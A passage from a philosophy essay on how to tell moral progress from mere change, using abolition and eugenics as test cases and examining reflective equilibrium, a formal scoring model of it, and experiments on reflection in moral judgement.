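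The same problem affects more limited debunking arguments. Let *p* be the claim that slavery is permissible, and let *B* be the fact that some planter believes *p*. Learning *B* should change the odds on *p* in this way:

odds of *p* after learning *B* = odds of *p* before × P(*B* if *p* is true) / P(*B* if *p* is false).

If the planter had a 95% chance of believing *p* whether or not it was true, the ratio is 1 and his belief is not evidence for or against *p*. Debunking his view only returns us to the odds we had before we heard it, so the view that slavery is wrong still needs evidence of its own. That view has causes too. The historian Christopher Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, traces the British campaign against the slave trade in the late 1780s to circumstances that the American Revolution and its aftermath created. If those circumstances would have led people to condemn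 the trade whether or not it was wrong, their condemnation also has a ratio of 1.

The same formula applies to Huemer's point about beliefs that go against bias. Suppose a slave trader has a 5% chance of coming to condemn the trade if it is wrong, and a 1% chance if it isn't. His conversion then multiplies the odds that the trade is wrong by five. John Newton, who wrote "Amazing Grace", was a slave-ship captain who came to look back on his work with horror. But according to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, he did so only after the abolitionist movement had begun to seriously challenge the trade, so the movement may explain his change of mind. Any ratio above 1 also assumes that people are more likely to condemn a practice if it is wrong than if it isn't, which Street's argument gives realists reason to doubt.

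We can sometimes detect bias by comparing two judgements by the same person. The eighteenth-century philosopher Condorcet argued that women should have equal rights immediately, because denying them violated their rights. He agreed that slavery also violated rights, but he feared economic collapse and the ruin of slave owners, so he proposed a gradual emancipation that would have kept most people born into slavery at the time enslaved for decades. Anderson attributes the difference to bias. She compares methods for countering such bias to double-blind medical trials, which give more confidence in a result without guaranteeing that it is true. Condorcet could have replied that emancipation was more expensive than women's suffrage, but whether an owner's losses can justify decades of slavery is itself a moral question.

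### Movement in one direction

In *Utilitarianism*, John Stuart Mill proposed comparing two pleasures by asking people who have experienced both. If all or almost all of them clearly prefer one, it is the better pleasure. We could try comparing two moral views the same way, by finding people who have held both and seeing which view they moved toward.

Taylor thinks Mill's argument is incoherent because it relies on what people happen to prefer. Someone addicted to smoking can't help wanting to smoke, but this doesn't show that they ought to. Moral goals are different from ordinary desires. If you stop wanting a strawberry ice cream, you no longer have a reason to get one, but if you stop caring about cruelty, there seems to be something wrong with you. So to tell whether a change in people's moral views is an improvement, we have to know why they changed.

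Taylor borrows a way to judge improvement from Alasdair MacIntyre's work on the history of science. Aristotelian physicists believed that nothing moves without a mover, so they struggled to explain why a cannonball keeps flying after it leaves the cannon. Theories of inertia explained both the flight and why the Aristotelians had been stuck, since steady motion doesn't need a mover. We can therefore tell a convincing story in which someone learns by moving from Aristotle to Galileo, but no equally convincing story about the opposite move.

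He thinks some moral changes have the same structure. In the mid-eighteenth century, the French authorities publicly tortured a man to death in a way that would horrify most people today. People at the time knew that pain was bad, but they also saw society as part of a meaningful cosmic order, in which a gruesome punishment could undo the evil of a gruesome crime. Once people had independent reasons to give up this cosmology, nothing was left to outweigh the pain.

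A person can also change their mind by clearing up a confusion. Taylor describes Pete, who screams at his parents and bullies his younger siblings because he half-consciously feels that the eldest child deserves more. When he puts this feeling into words, he rejects it, and the way the change came about makes him confident that he has grown morally. Taylor considers this the most common form of moral reasoning. But a family that believed the firstborn deserves more would say that someone had talked Pete out of what he was owed. We can describe his change as clearing up a confusion only if we already think that being the eldest doesn't entitle him to more.

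Abolition does fairly well by Taylor's standard. A former slaveholder could explain his old view by saying that he had profited from slavery and had never listened to slaves. Slaveholders had more trouble explaining why slaves ran away. In 1851 the physician Samuel Cartwright proposed that slaves who ran away had a disease, which he named drapetomania. This looks very much like the desperate expedients Taylor describes among the Aristotelians.

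Taylor claims only that such arguments show one view to be better than another, so a third view might be better than both. He also accepts that they may fail between very different cultures. His example is Aztec human sacrifice, which we hardly understand. Even within one society, people have to agree on who knows both views well enough to compare them. Southern planters might have said that only a man who had managed slaves was competent to judge slavery, while an abolitionist might have said that only a former slave was.

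### A trial in practice

Some philosophers think morality has a counterpart to the physicist's experiment. *John Stuart Mill and Experiments in Living* (Anderson 1991) describes a view on which people test an idea of the good by living according to it. John Dewey proposed something similar for moral principles, as the Prindle Institute for Ethics interview explains. We start with the principles we have, find out what happens when people live by them, and ask whether everyone concerned finds the results satisfactory. We also check ourselves for bias. Anderson thinks this is more reliable than judging imaginary cases. People often regret real decisions they thought about carefully, and they take imaginary decisions less seriously.

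Her main example is the abolition of slavery. Britain emancipated about 800,000 people in the Caribbean in 1833 and 1838, according to the American Historical Association. Readex's *Envisaging Freedom on the Eve of Emancipation* explains that the law set aside twenty million pounds to compensate the owners and forced most of the former slaves into a restrictive "apprenticeship" before full freedom. The historian Pieter Emmer writes in *The Big Disappointment* that opponents of abolition predicted a dramatic fall in plantation output, while abolitionists expected the freed people to become hard-working, God-fearing small farmers or well-paid plantation workers.

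On Emmer's account, the opponents were closer to the truth. Freed people left the plantations wherever they could get land. Planters offered higher wages, but this made the labour shortage worse, because people who needed only a little cash could earn it in fewer hours. The planters eventually brought in contract labourers from India, China and elsewhere. Emmer argues that the freed people gained personal freedom, but that their standard of living, life expectancy and education declined.

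Other historians blame the planters for what went wrong. Emmer admits that the evidence about living standards is thin, because planters kept detailed records of their slaves but people who left the plantations mostly disappeared from the records. Emancipation also wasn't a fair trial of free labour. EuropeNow's *Damon's Case and the Meaning of British Antislavery* notes that the Emancipation Act banned strikes and deliberate slow-downs, so the freed people couldn't bargain as free workers might. Britain also gradually withdrew the trade protection that had helped Caribbean sugar growers.

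Emmer's comparison between islands is more informative. On some small, crowded islands, plantations prospered after emancipation without imported labour. They declined mainly where freed people could get land of their own. So the fall in output partly reflected how much people disliked plantation work when they had an alternative, even one that Emmer thinks left them poorer. The fall disappointed the abolitionists, but it was also evidence against the claim that slaves had been content.

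*The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) argues that freed people in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States changed the experiment in free labor while it was under way by fighting over the terms on which they would work. Their struggle shaped what people understood by freedom and partly corrected racist beliefs about freed people. In all three countries, Anderson says, they ended up freer than they would have been if society had simply followed the moral arguments of many white abolitionists.

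The trial mostly failed if we judge it by sugar production, but mostly succeeded if we judge it by what the freed people chose for themselves. Anderson can favour their choices because she is a contractualist: she thinks the right moral principles are ones that everyone could agree to live by. She says so openly, but a planter in 1838 had no reason to accept contractualism. Hardly anyone today would restore slavery to raise sugar production, so most people hold a view about what should count before they look at the results.

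### A problem that those affected recognise

Philip Kitcher thinks of ethics as a social technology that people developed because they often fail to respond to each other's needs. He thinks people can make moral progress by solving problems without any idea of a perfect morality, just as doctors can make progress by curing diseases without any idea of perfect health. His main examples are the abolition of slavery, women's rights and gay rights, as Rottschaefer (2012) reports.

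To check for this sign, we ask the people affected by a practice what is wrong with it, then see whether the change fixes it. Even when nobody asked them, slaves made their objections clear by breaking tools, leaving plantations without permission, and killing and roasting the planters' pigs. Anderson interprets each act of resistance as a refusal to accept the system. Abolition solved their problem because it ended the practice they were resisting.

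Abolition also created a problem for planters, who could no longer find enough workers. Comparing the number of people on each side would favour abolition in most of the Caribbean, where slaves greatly outnumbered planters, but by that test abolition would not be an improvement in a society that enslaved a small minority to everyone else's benefit. Kitcher would ask what people would say in his ideal conversation, where sympathy is mutual. A planter who sympathised with his slaves would hardly complain about losing them. But this answer works because it requires the planter to care about them, which is a substantial moral assumption. Kitcher says that his account of progress doesn't rely on any prior notion of moral truth. Rottschaefer argues that it implicitly does, and at the least, something has to make the slaves' problem more important than the planters'.

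Buchanan and Powell reject the idea that morality has one function and that all moral progress consists in performing it better. They think there are several kinds of progress, including better motives and better compliance with valid moral norms. They also think an improvement is less commendable if it involves unnecessary harm or wrongdoing, and in an extreme case might not be progress at all. They compare the American Civil War, in which about 700,000 combatants died, with abolition in the British Empire, which they say happened without bloodshed, though that leaves out slave revolts such as the one in Demerara in 1823.

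Buchanan and Powell also suggest that a change may solve a problem only under certain conditions. Most liberal societies have stopped condemning unmarried women for having children, and this looks like progress. But Buchanan and Powell think it is just possible that the old norm would be worth keeping in an unjust society that gives poor unmarried mothers no support. Asking the women whether they dislike the norm would not settle this, because they might not foresee what would happen without it.

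### How eugenics would have done

In 1925, a supporter of eugenics could have claimed all five signs.

| Sign | What supporters could say | What counted against them |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | Their opponents didn't understand heredity | Their own research on heredity was poor |
| Bias | Religion and sentiment explained the old view | Eugenics flattered the people who supported it |
| One-way movement | Educated people were converting to eugenics | Few converts had any experience of sterilisation |
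| Trial in practice | Officials in California were satisfied with their programme | The patients had little say, and any effect on heredity would take generations |
| Recognised problem | Taxpayers and officials worried about the cost of institutions | The people facing sterilisation didn't ask for this solution |

Eugenics would have passed the tests of factual error, one-way movement and practical trial on the evidence that educated people generally trusted at the time. It would also have passed the bias test if they had examined only the old view for bias, and the problem test if they had asked only the taxpayers.

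The factual errors were not impossible to find. Many eugenicists believed that a single recessive gene caused "feeble-mindedness", so that a person needed two copies to be affected. Suppose the gene has frequency *q* and people mate at random. Then *q*² of the population are affected and 2*q*(1 − *q*) carry one copy. If nobody who is affected has children, the gene's frequency in the next generation is

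*q*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *q*²) = *q* / (1 + *q*).

This means 1/*q* increases by exactly 1 each generation. If 1% of people are affected, *q* is 0.1 and 1/*q* is 10. Reducing this to one in a thousand requires 1/*q* to reach about 31.6, which takes 22 generations, or over five hundred years. Reducing it to one in ten thousand takes 90 generations. The geneticist R. C. Punnett published a calculation of this kind in 1917.

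The calculation didn't end the argument, because eugenicists could point out that sterilisation would reduce the number of affected people by 17% in the first generation alone. Facts alone can't settle whether that reduction could justify sterilising people by force. The belief that a single gene caused the condition was also wrong, which invalidates the calculation for both sides, but few people knew that in 1925. A sign of improvement that depends on identifying factual errors is therefore limited by the science of its time.

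Examining both sides for bias would have helped more. Supporters of eugenics were mostly educated and fairly prosperous, and they concluded that people like themselves should have more children and poor people fewer. G. K. Chesterton argued in *Eugenics and Other Evils* (1922) that the movement served the interests of the rich. Evidence of bias would not have settled the question by itself, since it discredits eugenics without supporting the older view, but it would still have been a good reason not to sterilize anyone.

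The other three tests would have gone differently if the people facing sterilisation had taken part in them. Some did take part formally. Carrie Buck, the young woman in the Virginia case, had a hearing and a lawyer, but the lawyer had served on the board of the institution seeking to sterilise her, and he called no witnesses for her. A record would still have shown that she had an opportunity to object, so almost anything can pass a test that requires only that those affected had a hearing.

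Requiring her actual agreement would have stopped the operation. That requirement is a stronger moral assumption than it may seem, and eugenicists had an answer to it. They spoke for future generations, who could not be consulted. They said these generations, who would inherit whatever the present one passed on, were the people most affected by the policy, and that their welfare justified a few sterilisations.

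## How reflective equilibrium revises moral views

Using any of the five signs requires some moral assumption. Reflective equilibrium is a method for people who accept that they must start from moral views they already hold. They adjust their principles and their judgements about particular cases in light of each other, and reach equilibrium when everything fits together and they see no reason for further changes.

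The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Reflective Equilibrium* describes reflective equilibrium as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. Philosophers use it more often than they recommend it, since anyone who tests a principle against examples is probably using some form of it.

### Choosing which judgements to start from

The method began in logic. In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman asked what justifies a rule of inference. Norman Daniels, who did much to develop the method, explains Goodman's answer in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*. We accept a rule because it fits the particular inferences we think are good, and we give up an inference if it breaks a rule we refuse to abandon. For example, someone who has watched a roulette ball land on red five times may feel sure that black is due. This inference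 conflicts with rules that explain many inferences they accept, so they should give it up and keep the rules.

John Rawls applied the idea to ethics and named it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He starts only from considered judgements, which a person makes with adequate information, in calm conditions and without a personal stake. *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough* (Rechnitzer and Schmidt, 2022) also lists among his conditions that the person is clear-headed, wants to get the answer right, and is fairly confident of it or has held it steadily for some time. Rawls wanted to exclude the usual sources of error, but he didn't claim that the remaining judgements are likely to be true.

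In 1750, a planter's opinion of slavery would fail these conditions because his income depended on slavery. The opinion of a comfortable person with no money in plantations might pass, if they had calmly and confidently believed all their life that slavery is permissible. The slaves' opinions would fail because they stood to gain from abolition. Rawls intended the condition about personal interest to guard against bias, but here it would exclude the people who knew most about slavery.

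Rechnitzer and Schmidt would drop the conditions, partly because judgements that are partial or hesitant can still be valuable. They think people should include such judgements and deal with possible bias while comparing them with everything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of what the confidence condition could exclude. Someone with far-right views may feel faintly drawn to equality and liberty without being confident about either. If they discard these hesitant judgements at the start, they lose the ones most likely to change their mind.

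At the other extreme, some judgements are so firm that Rawls expects any acceptable theory to respect them, such as the convictions that racial discrimination and religious intolerance are unjust. He calls these provisional fixed points, and one of his examples is Lincoln's remark, "If slavery is not wrong, nothing is wrong." We never expect to withdraw such a judgement, but we could. Rawls therefore accepts that reflection may overturn any moral view, in the sense that none is exempt from review, but he predicts that some will survive.

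### Changing the principle or the judgement

In Harman's Room 306 case, the principle that we should always save the greater number conflicts with the judgement that a doctor must not cut up a healthy person for their organs. Someone who holds both has to give up one.

Most people would change the principle, perhaps to "save the greater number unless you would have to kill someone to do it". This protects the patient in Room 306, but it forbids turning the trolley onto the side track, which most people think is permissible. So they need another change. They might distinguish killing someone as a means from killing someone as a side effect, or decide that turning the trolley is wrong after all. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who helped make the trolley problem famous, eventually concluded that turning it is wrong, and Rechnitzer has reconstructed her argument as a use of reflective equilibrium.

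A new comparison can also change a judgement without appeal to any principle. Daniels gives the example of rationing medical care by age. Many people at first think this is as bad as rationing by race. But unlike race, age changes for everyone, so a rule that gives people more care when they are young and less when they are old doesn't favour one group over another if it applies throughout their lives. Someone who notices this may come to think that rationing by age is sometimes acceptable, which Daniels calls a moral surprise.

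All these changes depend on what the person finds convincing. They drop even an elegant principle if they still can't believe it after considering what it implies. This is why the method appeals to people who distrust grand moral theories, but it also means that a person who is hard to convince may hardly change their views.

### Considering rival theories

Rawls uses the term "narrow reflective equilibrium" for what someone reaches by only making the views they started with consistent. A utilitarian and a libertarian could each reach one without learning which of them is right. Rawls compared this to grammar, where a linguist can work out the rules behind the sentences a speaker finds acceptable and nobody asks whether the speaker ought to have those rules. In ethics we do ask whether people ought to hold their views, because a slaveholder's views might be as consistent as anyone's.

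To reach *wide* reflective equilibrium, a person also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from fields such as psychology and economics. Ideally they would consider every principle they could plausibly hold and every argument about it. Rawls doubted that anyone could do this and settled for comparing his own theory of justice with a few familiar alternatives, mainly utilitarianism. How wide an equilibrium is also depends on which theories people have thought of by then. If Nagel is right that someone living under feudalism lacked the ideas behind freedom of religion, that person could have considered every available theory without finding one that justified religious freedom.

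Rawls's best-known argument uses the original position, in which people choose principles for their society without knowing what place they will have in it. He thinks that because the choice is fair, it supports the principles they would choose. But if the original position led to repugnant principles, Rawls would change its description until it didn't. R. M. Hare and other critics called this rigging the contract. If Rawls designs the original position to produce the results he already believes in, it is hard to see how it can give him a further reason to believe them.

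Daniels answers with an independence constraint, under which a background theory adds support to a principle only if people have some reason to accept the theory apart from the judgements that the principle already explains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with someone who is convinced that nobody should be very badly off and adopts a principle of justice that says so. This person then defends the principle with two further theories. One is that nobody should be badly off except through their own choices, and the other is that nobody is responsible for their choices. Together these theories support the principle, but they add nothing to the original conviction if the person's only reason for thinking that nobody is responsible for their choices is that nobody should be very badly off. They would add something if the belief about responsibility were based on, say,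 evidence from neuroscience.

Daniels's constraint can expose a common kind of rationalisation. If a slaveholder's only reason for believing that the people he enslaved were naturally inferior was that this made sense of slavery, the belief would give slavery no extra support. But he might have relied on everyday experience of people whom slavery had denied any chance to show their abilities. That experience could have looked like independent evidence and satisfied the constraint, even though slavery had produced it.

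DePaul considers the constraint unnecessary, because a person who invents background theories to suit their moral judgements isn't really using the method. That is true of deliberate cheating, but people can also argue in a circle without noticing. Another critic, D. W. Haslett, objected that the constraint encourages people to hold back some of their judgements to use later as independent support. Carl Knight replied that this wouldn't work, because not mentioning a judgement that supports the principle doesn't make it independent.

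### How far a person can move

DePaul also distinguishes conservative from radical versions of the method. A conservative version gives special weight to the judgements a person starts with, and later changes are mostly corrections to them. The radical version, which DePaul defends, gives those judgements no special weight. Someone might read Marx or Nietzsche, come to see nearly everything differently, and end up with moral views that have little connection with their old ones. If they find the new views more convincing after considering the alternatives, they have used the method properly.

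DePaul thought most philosophers had the conservative version in mind, but Rawls allows that a person's sense of justice may undergo a radical shift. The remaining disagreement is fairly small. Catherine Elgin, for example, thinks people can give up their starting judgements for good reasons, but that these judgements deserve a presumption in their favour because people could otherwise make their views fit together by ignoring whatever doesn't fit. Baumberger and Brun, in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding*, develop Elgin's approach and likewise argue that reflective equilibrium requires more than a coherent set of views.

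Both versions could be dangerous. The conservative version would have been little use to someone in 1750 who needed to change their mind about slavery. The radical version might have helped them, but it might also have turned a decent person in 1925 into an enthusiastic eugenicist.

Other versions change whose judgements count. Rawls and Daniels originally described one person working alone, but Rawls later hoped that people with different religions and philosophies would each reach an equilibrium that included the same political principles. For their study of disadvantage, Jonathan Wolff and Avner de Shalit interviewed disadvantaged people and those who provide services to them, and revised their theory in response. Alice Baderin would use the public's judgements about cases but not its theories. She thinks a philosopher's own judgements about cases are seldom independent of the principles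 the philosopher hopes to test. In 1750, methods like these could have brought in slaves' opinions of slavery, but only if someone had asked for them.

François Schroeter describes a version of reflective equilibrium in which people make their vague moral ideas more precise, see which of them conflict, and revise those. This version doesn't aim at principles, so it suits philosophers who doubt that morality has general ones. But it also removes one source of pressure to change, since nobody has to explain their judgements with a few simple rules.

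### A formal model

Descriptions like these leave it unclear how much change a given gain in fit justifies. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) address this by turning the method into a model that a computer can run. They represent a topic as *N* yes-or-no questions and the logical relations between the answers. A person's *commitments* are the answers they accept, and they don't have to answer every question. A *theory* is a consistent set of answers that serves as principles. The model gives each combination of commitments and a theory three scores, each between 0 and 1.

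- *Account* measures how well the theory matches the commitments. Count 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each thing the theory implies on which the person has no view. If the total is *D*, account is 1 − (*D*/*N*)².
- *Systematicity* measures how much follows from how few principles. If *p* principles have *c* implications, including the principles themselves, systematicity is 1 − ((*p* − 1)/*c*)². A theory with a single principle always scores 1, and a theory with none scores 0.
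- *Faithfulness* measures how much is left of the starting commitments. If the person has dropped or reversed *L* of them, faithfulness is 1 − (*L*/*N*)². Adding new commitments costs nothing.

The overall score is a weighted sum,

*Z* = *a* × account + *s* × systematicity + *f* × faithfulness,

where the weights *a*, *s* and *f* add up to 1. The person first holds their commitments fixed and picks the theory that gives the highest *Z*. They then hold that theory fixed and pick the commitments that give the highest *Z*. They repeat the two steps until neither changes anything. This always happens eventually, because *Z* never falls and there are only so many combinations.

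The person doesn't always stop at the best available combination of commitments and theory. In the model, a combination counts as a reflective equilibrium only if no other scores higher and the theory is consistent with the commitments. When Beisbart and colleagues ran the process from 500 random starting points, it reached a highest-scoring combination 95% of the time. In three quarters of those cases, the theory also implied every commitment and nothing else.

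In one example of reflective equilibrium, a person considers seven questions. They start with five judgements, numbered 3 to 7, and no view on two possible principles, numbered 1 and 2. Principle 1 implies judgements 3, 4 and 5 but contradicts 6. Principle 2 implies judgements 5, 6 and 7 but contradicts 4. The weights are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

At the first step, the best theory consists of principle 2 and judgement 3, which has to be a separate principle because principle 2 doesn't imply it. The person then drops judgement 4, which contradicts the theory, and accepts everything the theory implies. At the third step, a simpler theory containing only principle 2 scores slightly better. Once judgement 3 is no longer part of the theory, the person does better to drop it too. They end up with principle 2 and three of their five starting judgements.

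The person gave up judgement 3 because it was isolated, not because anyone had found anything wrong with it, and the decision was close. Removing it from the theory added 1/49 to systematicity and took 1/49 from account, which was an improvement only because systematicity had the larger weight. Giving up the judgement itself then added 1/49 to account and took 3/49 from faithfulness, which was an improvement only because account had more than three times the weight of faithfulness. If faithfulness had a weight of 0.12 and systematicity 0.53, the person would have kept the judgement.

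The result also depended on chance. At the first step, principle 1 together with judgement 7 would have scored equally well, and the model breaks such ties at random. If the person had started with that pair, they would have finished with principle 1, which contradicts principle 2. So the same person, with the same judgements and weights, can reach either of two incompatible equilibria. Rawls said that the course of reflection could affect which principles a person settles on, but he set the question aside.

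The model covers only narrow equilibrium, though Beisbart and colleagues suggest that it could include background theories through the logical relations between answers. It also treats all commitments as equally firm, so it has no provisional fixed points, though they say that adding a weight for each commitment would be straightforward. The kind of conversion that interests DePaul would be harder to add. In the model, people change their commitments only to improve the fit with a theory or to stay close to where they began, whereas someone who reads Nietzsche may simply come to see a case differently.

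### What could justify the weights?

In an invented example about Room 306, a person can keep their conviction that the doctor must not cut up the healthy patient and accept a complicated theory with several exceptions, or drop the conviction for the tidier theory that we should always save the greater number. The scores below are made up, and they assume that the conviction is important enough that dropping it would reduce faithfulness considerably.

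| | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | *Z* with weights 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | *Z* with weights 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the conviction | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Drop the conviction | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.74 |

The person should conclude that the doctor may kill the patient under the weights from the seven-question example, but that he may not under weights that favour faithfulness. Subtracting one row from the other shows that dropping the conviction scores higher whenever *f* is less than *s* + *a*/4. The facts about the doctor and the patient are the same in both columns, so only the weights determine whether the person reaches a verdict that most people find monstrous.

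Beisbart and colleagues chose their weights for illustration and didn't claim they are correct. They mention three ways to choose weights: find ones that make the method give plausible results, let them depend on the topic, or let each person decide. If each person decides, people can describe almost any change of mind as reflective equilibrium by finding weights that fit it, and the method gives them little guidance.

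Looking for plausible results is circular in the same way as testing a process on questions whose answers we think we know, because we would judge plausibility by our present moral views. Someone certain about Room 306 would reject any weights that allowed the doctor to kill the patient, while a convinced utilitarian would see nothing wrong with them. We could reduce the circularity by setting the weights on some other topic and applying them to the disputed one, in the spirit of Daniels's independence constraint. But weights that work well in logic, where a few rules explain a great deal, may be wrong for ethics. Followers of the philosopher W. D. Ross, for instance, think there are several basic duties with no simpler principle behind them, so they would see no reason to give systematicity a weight of 0.55.

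We might instead ask why each score should count. Beisbart and colleagues give two reasons for valuing faithfulness. One is that starting commitments have some credibility of their own. If so, people with better starting views should give faithfulness more weight, but someone in 1750 could not reliably tell how good their starting views were. The other is that a person who abandons too many of their commitments may no longer be discussing the same subject. This seems to justify giving faithfulness only a small weight, since someone who changes their mind about Room 306 is still talking about when it is permissible to kill.

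Sometimes we don't need to choose between sets of weights. Beisbart and colleagues prove that if several sets lead to the same highest-scoring combinations, so does any mixture of them. A verdict that holds across a wide range of weights is therefore more secure than one that depends on a particular set. The invented verdict about Room 306 doesn't have this security. If we treated all possible weights as equally likely, dropping the conviction would score higher for 60% of them and keeping it for the other 40%.

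### An abhorrent judgement that survives

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath think that a person can use reflective equilibrium flawlessly and still end up with beliefs they have no good reason to hold. Kelly and McGrath don't fault the method for leading to false beliefs, since even the best methods of science can do that.

Kelly and McGrath give the example of the judgement that "One is morally required to occasionally kill randomly." Someone could make this judgement calmly and confidently, with adequate information and nothing to gain, so it would count as a considered judgement. If it conflicted with their other views, they could adjust those views instead, and they might reach an equilibrium that included it. Kelly and McGrath contrast this person with a biologist who begins with baseless assumptions about fruit flies. If the biologist applies the best scientific methods correctly, they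 will have to correct or abandon those assumptions.

Kelly and McGrath conclude that reflective equilibrium would work only if people started from judgements that were already reasonable to some degree. The interesting question is then what makes a starting judgement reasonable, which the method doesn't explain.

Rechnitzer and Schmidt first reply that the mere possibility of such a result doesn't discredit the method, because a judgement that seems absurd to us may still be justifiable. This reply is hard to take seriously as a defence of random killing, but it is more persuasive as a general warning. Many people in 1750 would have found it absurd to abolish slavery everywhere, and a method that ruled out whatever seemed absurd to them would have ruled out abolition.

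Rechnitzer and Schmidt also reply that Kelly and McGrath make the process sound much easier than it is. People have to reconcile a judgement with everything else they believe and answer other people's objections. Someone who thinks that random killing is sometimes required would need to say how often, who should do it, and why the usual reasons against killing don't apply. Rechnitzer and Schmidt think the judgement would be extremely unlikely to survive.

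The formal model gives this some support, since a judgement that no simple principle explains tends to disappear. But judgement 3 disappeared for the same reason, and it might have been true. Someone in 1750 who felt uneasy about slavery, but whose other beliefs all implied that it was permissible, would have faced the same pressure to give up that unease. The random-killing example may also be too favourable to the defenders, because the judgement is so isolated. The belief that slavery is permissible fitted with many people's views about property, scripture and social rank, so demanding coherence would have protected it.

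Knight compares reflective equilibrium with science. A scientist with a cast-iron commitment to creationism may reach unreasonable conclusions while appearing to follow scientific procedure, and we don't blame the procedure. Kelly and McGrath can answer that this scientist is doing science badly, because someone who did it well would give up creationism when the evidence went against it. A defender of reflective equilibrium can likewise say that someone with a cast-iron commitment to random killing is using the method badly, since it requires people to treat every judgement as open to revision. This reply covers people who refuse to reconsider, but not someone who reconsiders honestly and still finds the judgement convincing. If Harman is right that nobody observes wrongness the way biologists observe flies, nothing further may force this person to change their mind.

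Kelly and McGrath's own remedy also has a difficulty. We need a reason to exclude the random-killing judgement at the start, and the obvious reason is that random killing is wrong. Rechnitzer and Schmidt argue that people would have to justify any such filter on starting judgements through reflective equilibrium without the filter. A slaveholder choosing a filter for reasonable moral judgements would presumably have chosen one that allowed his own views.

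A simpler option for defenders is to give up the claim that reaching equilibrium is enough for justification, as Scanlon does. He holds that we can accept that someone has searched for reflective equilibrium carefully and with knowledge of the facts, and still deny that they are justified in believing the principles they arrived at. On his view, we have to judge whether the particular choices they made along the way were good ones. This answers the objection, but only by agreeing with Kelly and McGrath that justification depends on something other than equilibrium.

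### Does the method settle anything?

McPherson, in *The methodological irrelevance of reflective equilibrium*, thinks philosophers should stop appealing to the method altogether. He argues that people have two good reasons to want a method in ethics, and that reflective equilibrium helps with neither. They may doubt that moral inquiry can succeed at all, given how much people disagree and how easily emotion and self-interest influence them. Or they may have traced a moral disagreement back to a disagreement about how to reason, and want to know who is reasoning correctly.

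On the first, McPherson points out that Rawls presented the method mainly as a way of describing people's moral sensibilities, and explicitly set aside the question of which moral theory is correct. If description is the only aim, bias and disagreement aren't a problem, because we can describe a biased person's moral outlook as accurately as anyone else's. But then we learn nothing about whether slavery is wrong. If we describe people's judgements as a step towards finding out what is right, we have to rely on those judgements, and the doubts about them return.

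An example of the second is the dispute about whether to trust general principles or reactions to strange cases. It matters because consequentialism is much easier to defend if principles come first. Singer distrusts the common reaction to the footbridge case, while other philosophers build whole theories around such reactions. Reflective equilibrium does not settle the dispute, though it seems to take a position, since Rawls allows considered judgements at every level of generality and gives none of them automatic priority. Singer can put his evolutionary argument into the process as a background theory and revise the judgement about the footbridge, while his opponent can find the same argument unconvincing and keep the judgement. Both have followed the method, and they still disagree about the footbridge and about how to reason. The formal model has the same gap in a more precise form,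 because they would have to settle their dispute before they could agree on the weights *a*, *s* and *f*.

Singer called the method "close to vacuous", and Scanlon admits that the charge is largely correct. He answers that the method does rule out declaring any class of judgements justified before the process begins, or leaving any class of considered judgements out of the process. So it is incompatible with, for example, a theory that treats certain moral rules as self-evident and beyond revision.

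Scanlon shows that reflective equilibrium has some content, but McPherson complains that it doesn't resolve the disputes that made people want a method, and Scanlon's two rules leave most of those disputes unresolved. A defender can fairly reply that this is too much to ask, since the advice to consider all the evidence is good even though it doesn't settle any scientific dispute either. But a scientist who wants others to accept a surprising result has to show them the evidence, not just report having considered it. Similarly, people who conclude by reflective equilibrium that the doctor may cut up the patient in Room 306 don't give others much reason to agree just by saying they used the method. They have to say which judgements they gave up, and why those and not others.

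## What reflection does to moral judgement in experiments

Reflective equilibrium can correct a person's moral views only if thinking about a judgement sometimes changes it. Psychologists and philosophers have tested whether it does by asking people, including professional philosophers, to think harder about puzzle cases.

Experiments like these could find four effects of reflection. It might change people's judgements, or make them steadier, so that a person gives the same answer next week or when the question's wording changes. It might also bring people closer to agreement, or make their judgements better. Any of these can happen without the others. Suppose sixty people in a hundred approve of an act and forty condemn it. If reflection makes twenty people on each side switch, forty people have changed their minds but the group is as divided as before. If all hundred come to approve, they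 agree, but they may all be wrong.

### Does thinking longer change the answer?

Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, reported that reflection changes moral judgement. In their first experiment, people who solved a few short maths puzzles with tempting wrong answers before considering moral dilemmas gave more utilitarian answers, so they were more willing to approve of harming one person to save several. In the second experiment (142 participants, according to Sýkora's team in *Reflektovani a usuzovani v moralnim rozhodovani*), people read about an adult brother and sister who choose to have sex, along with a strong or a weak argument that this was acceptable. The strong argument persuaded people more than the weak one, but only if they had time to think.

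A defender of reflection would hope for this result, because it suggests that people who stop to think respond to how good an argument is. But other researchers have not been able to repeat it. A later paper with the same title, *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022), describes two attempts with Czech students. Among 347 students, neither the strength of the argument nor two minutes of thinking time made any difference. Among 717, the strong argument was very slightly more persuasive, whether or not students had time to think. The original finding may depend on the people or the setting, though the simpler explanation is that it was a fluke. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an online record of replications, lists two more failed replications. In one, people who saw the maths puzzles first did not give more utilitarian answers.

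Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2021), in *On Second Thought*, tried harder to make people reflect. Across five experiments with about 1,800 people, they made some participants wait 40 to 60 seconds before answering, promised others double pay for a correct answer, told others they would have to explain their answers, and gave others a maths puzzle first. None of the cases was a moral one. In the first, Wanda reads the correct time from a clock that stopped days ago, and participants had to say whether she knows the time, which most philosophers deny.

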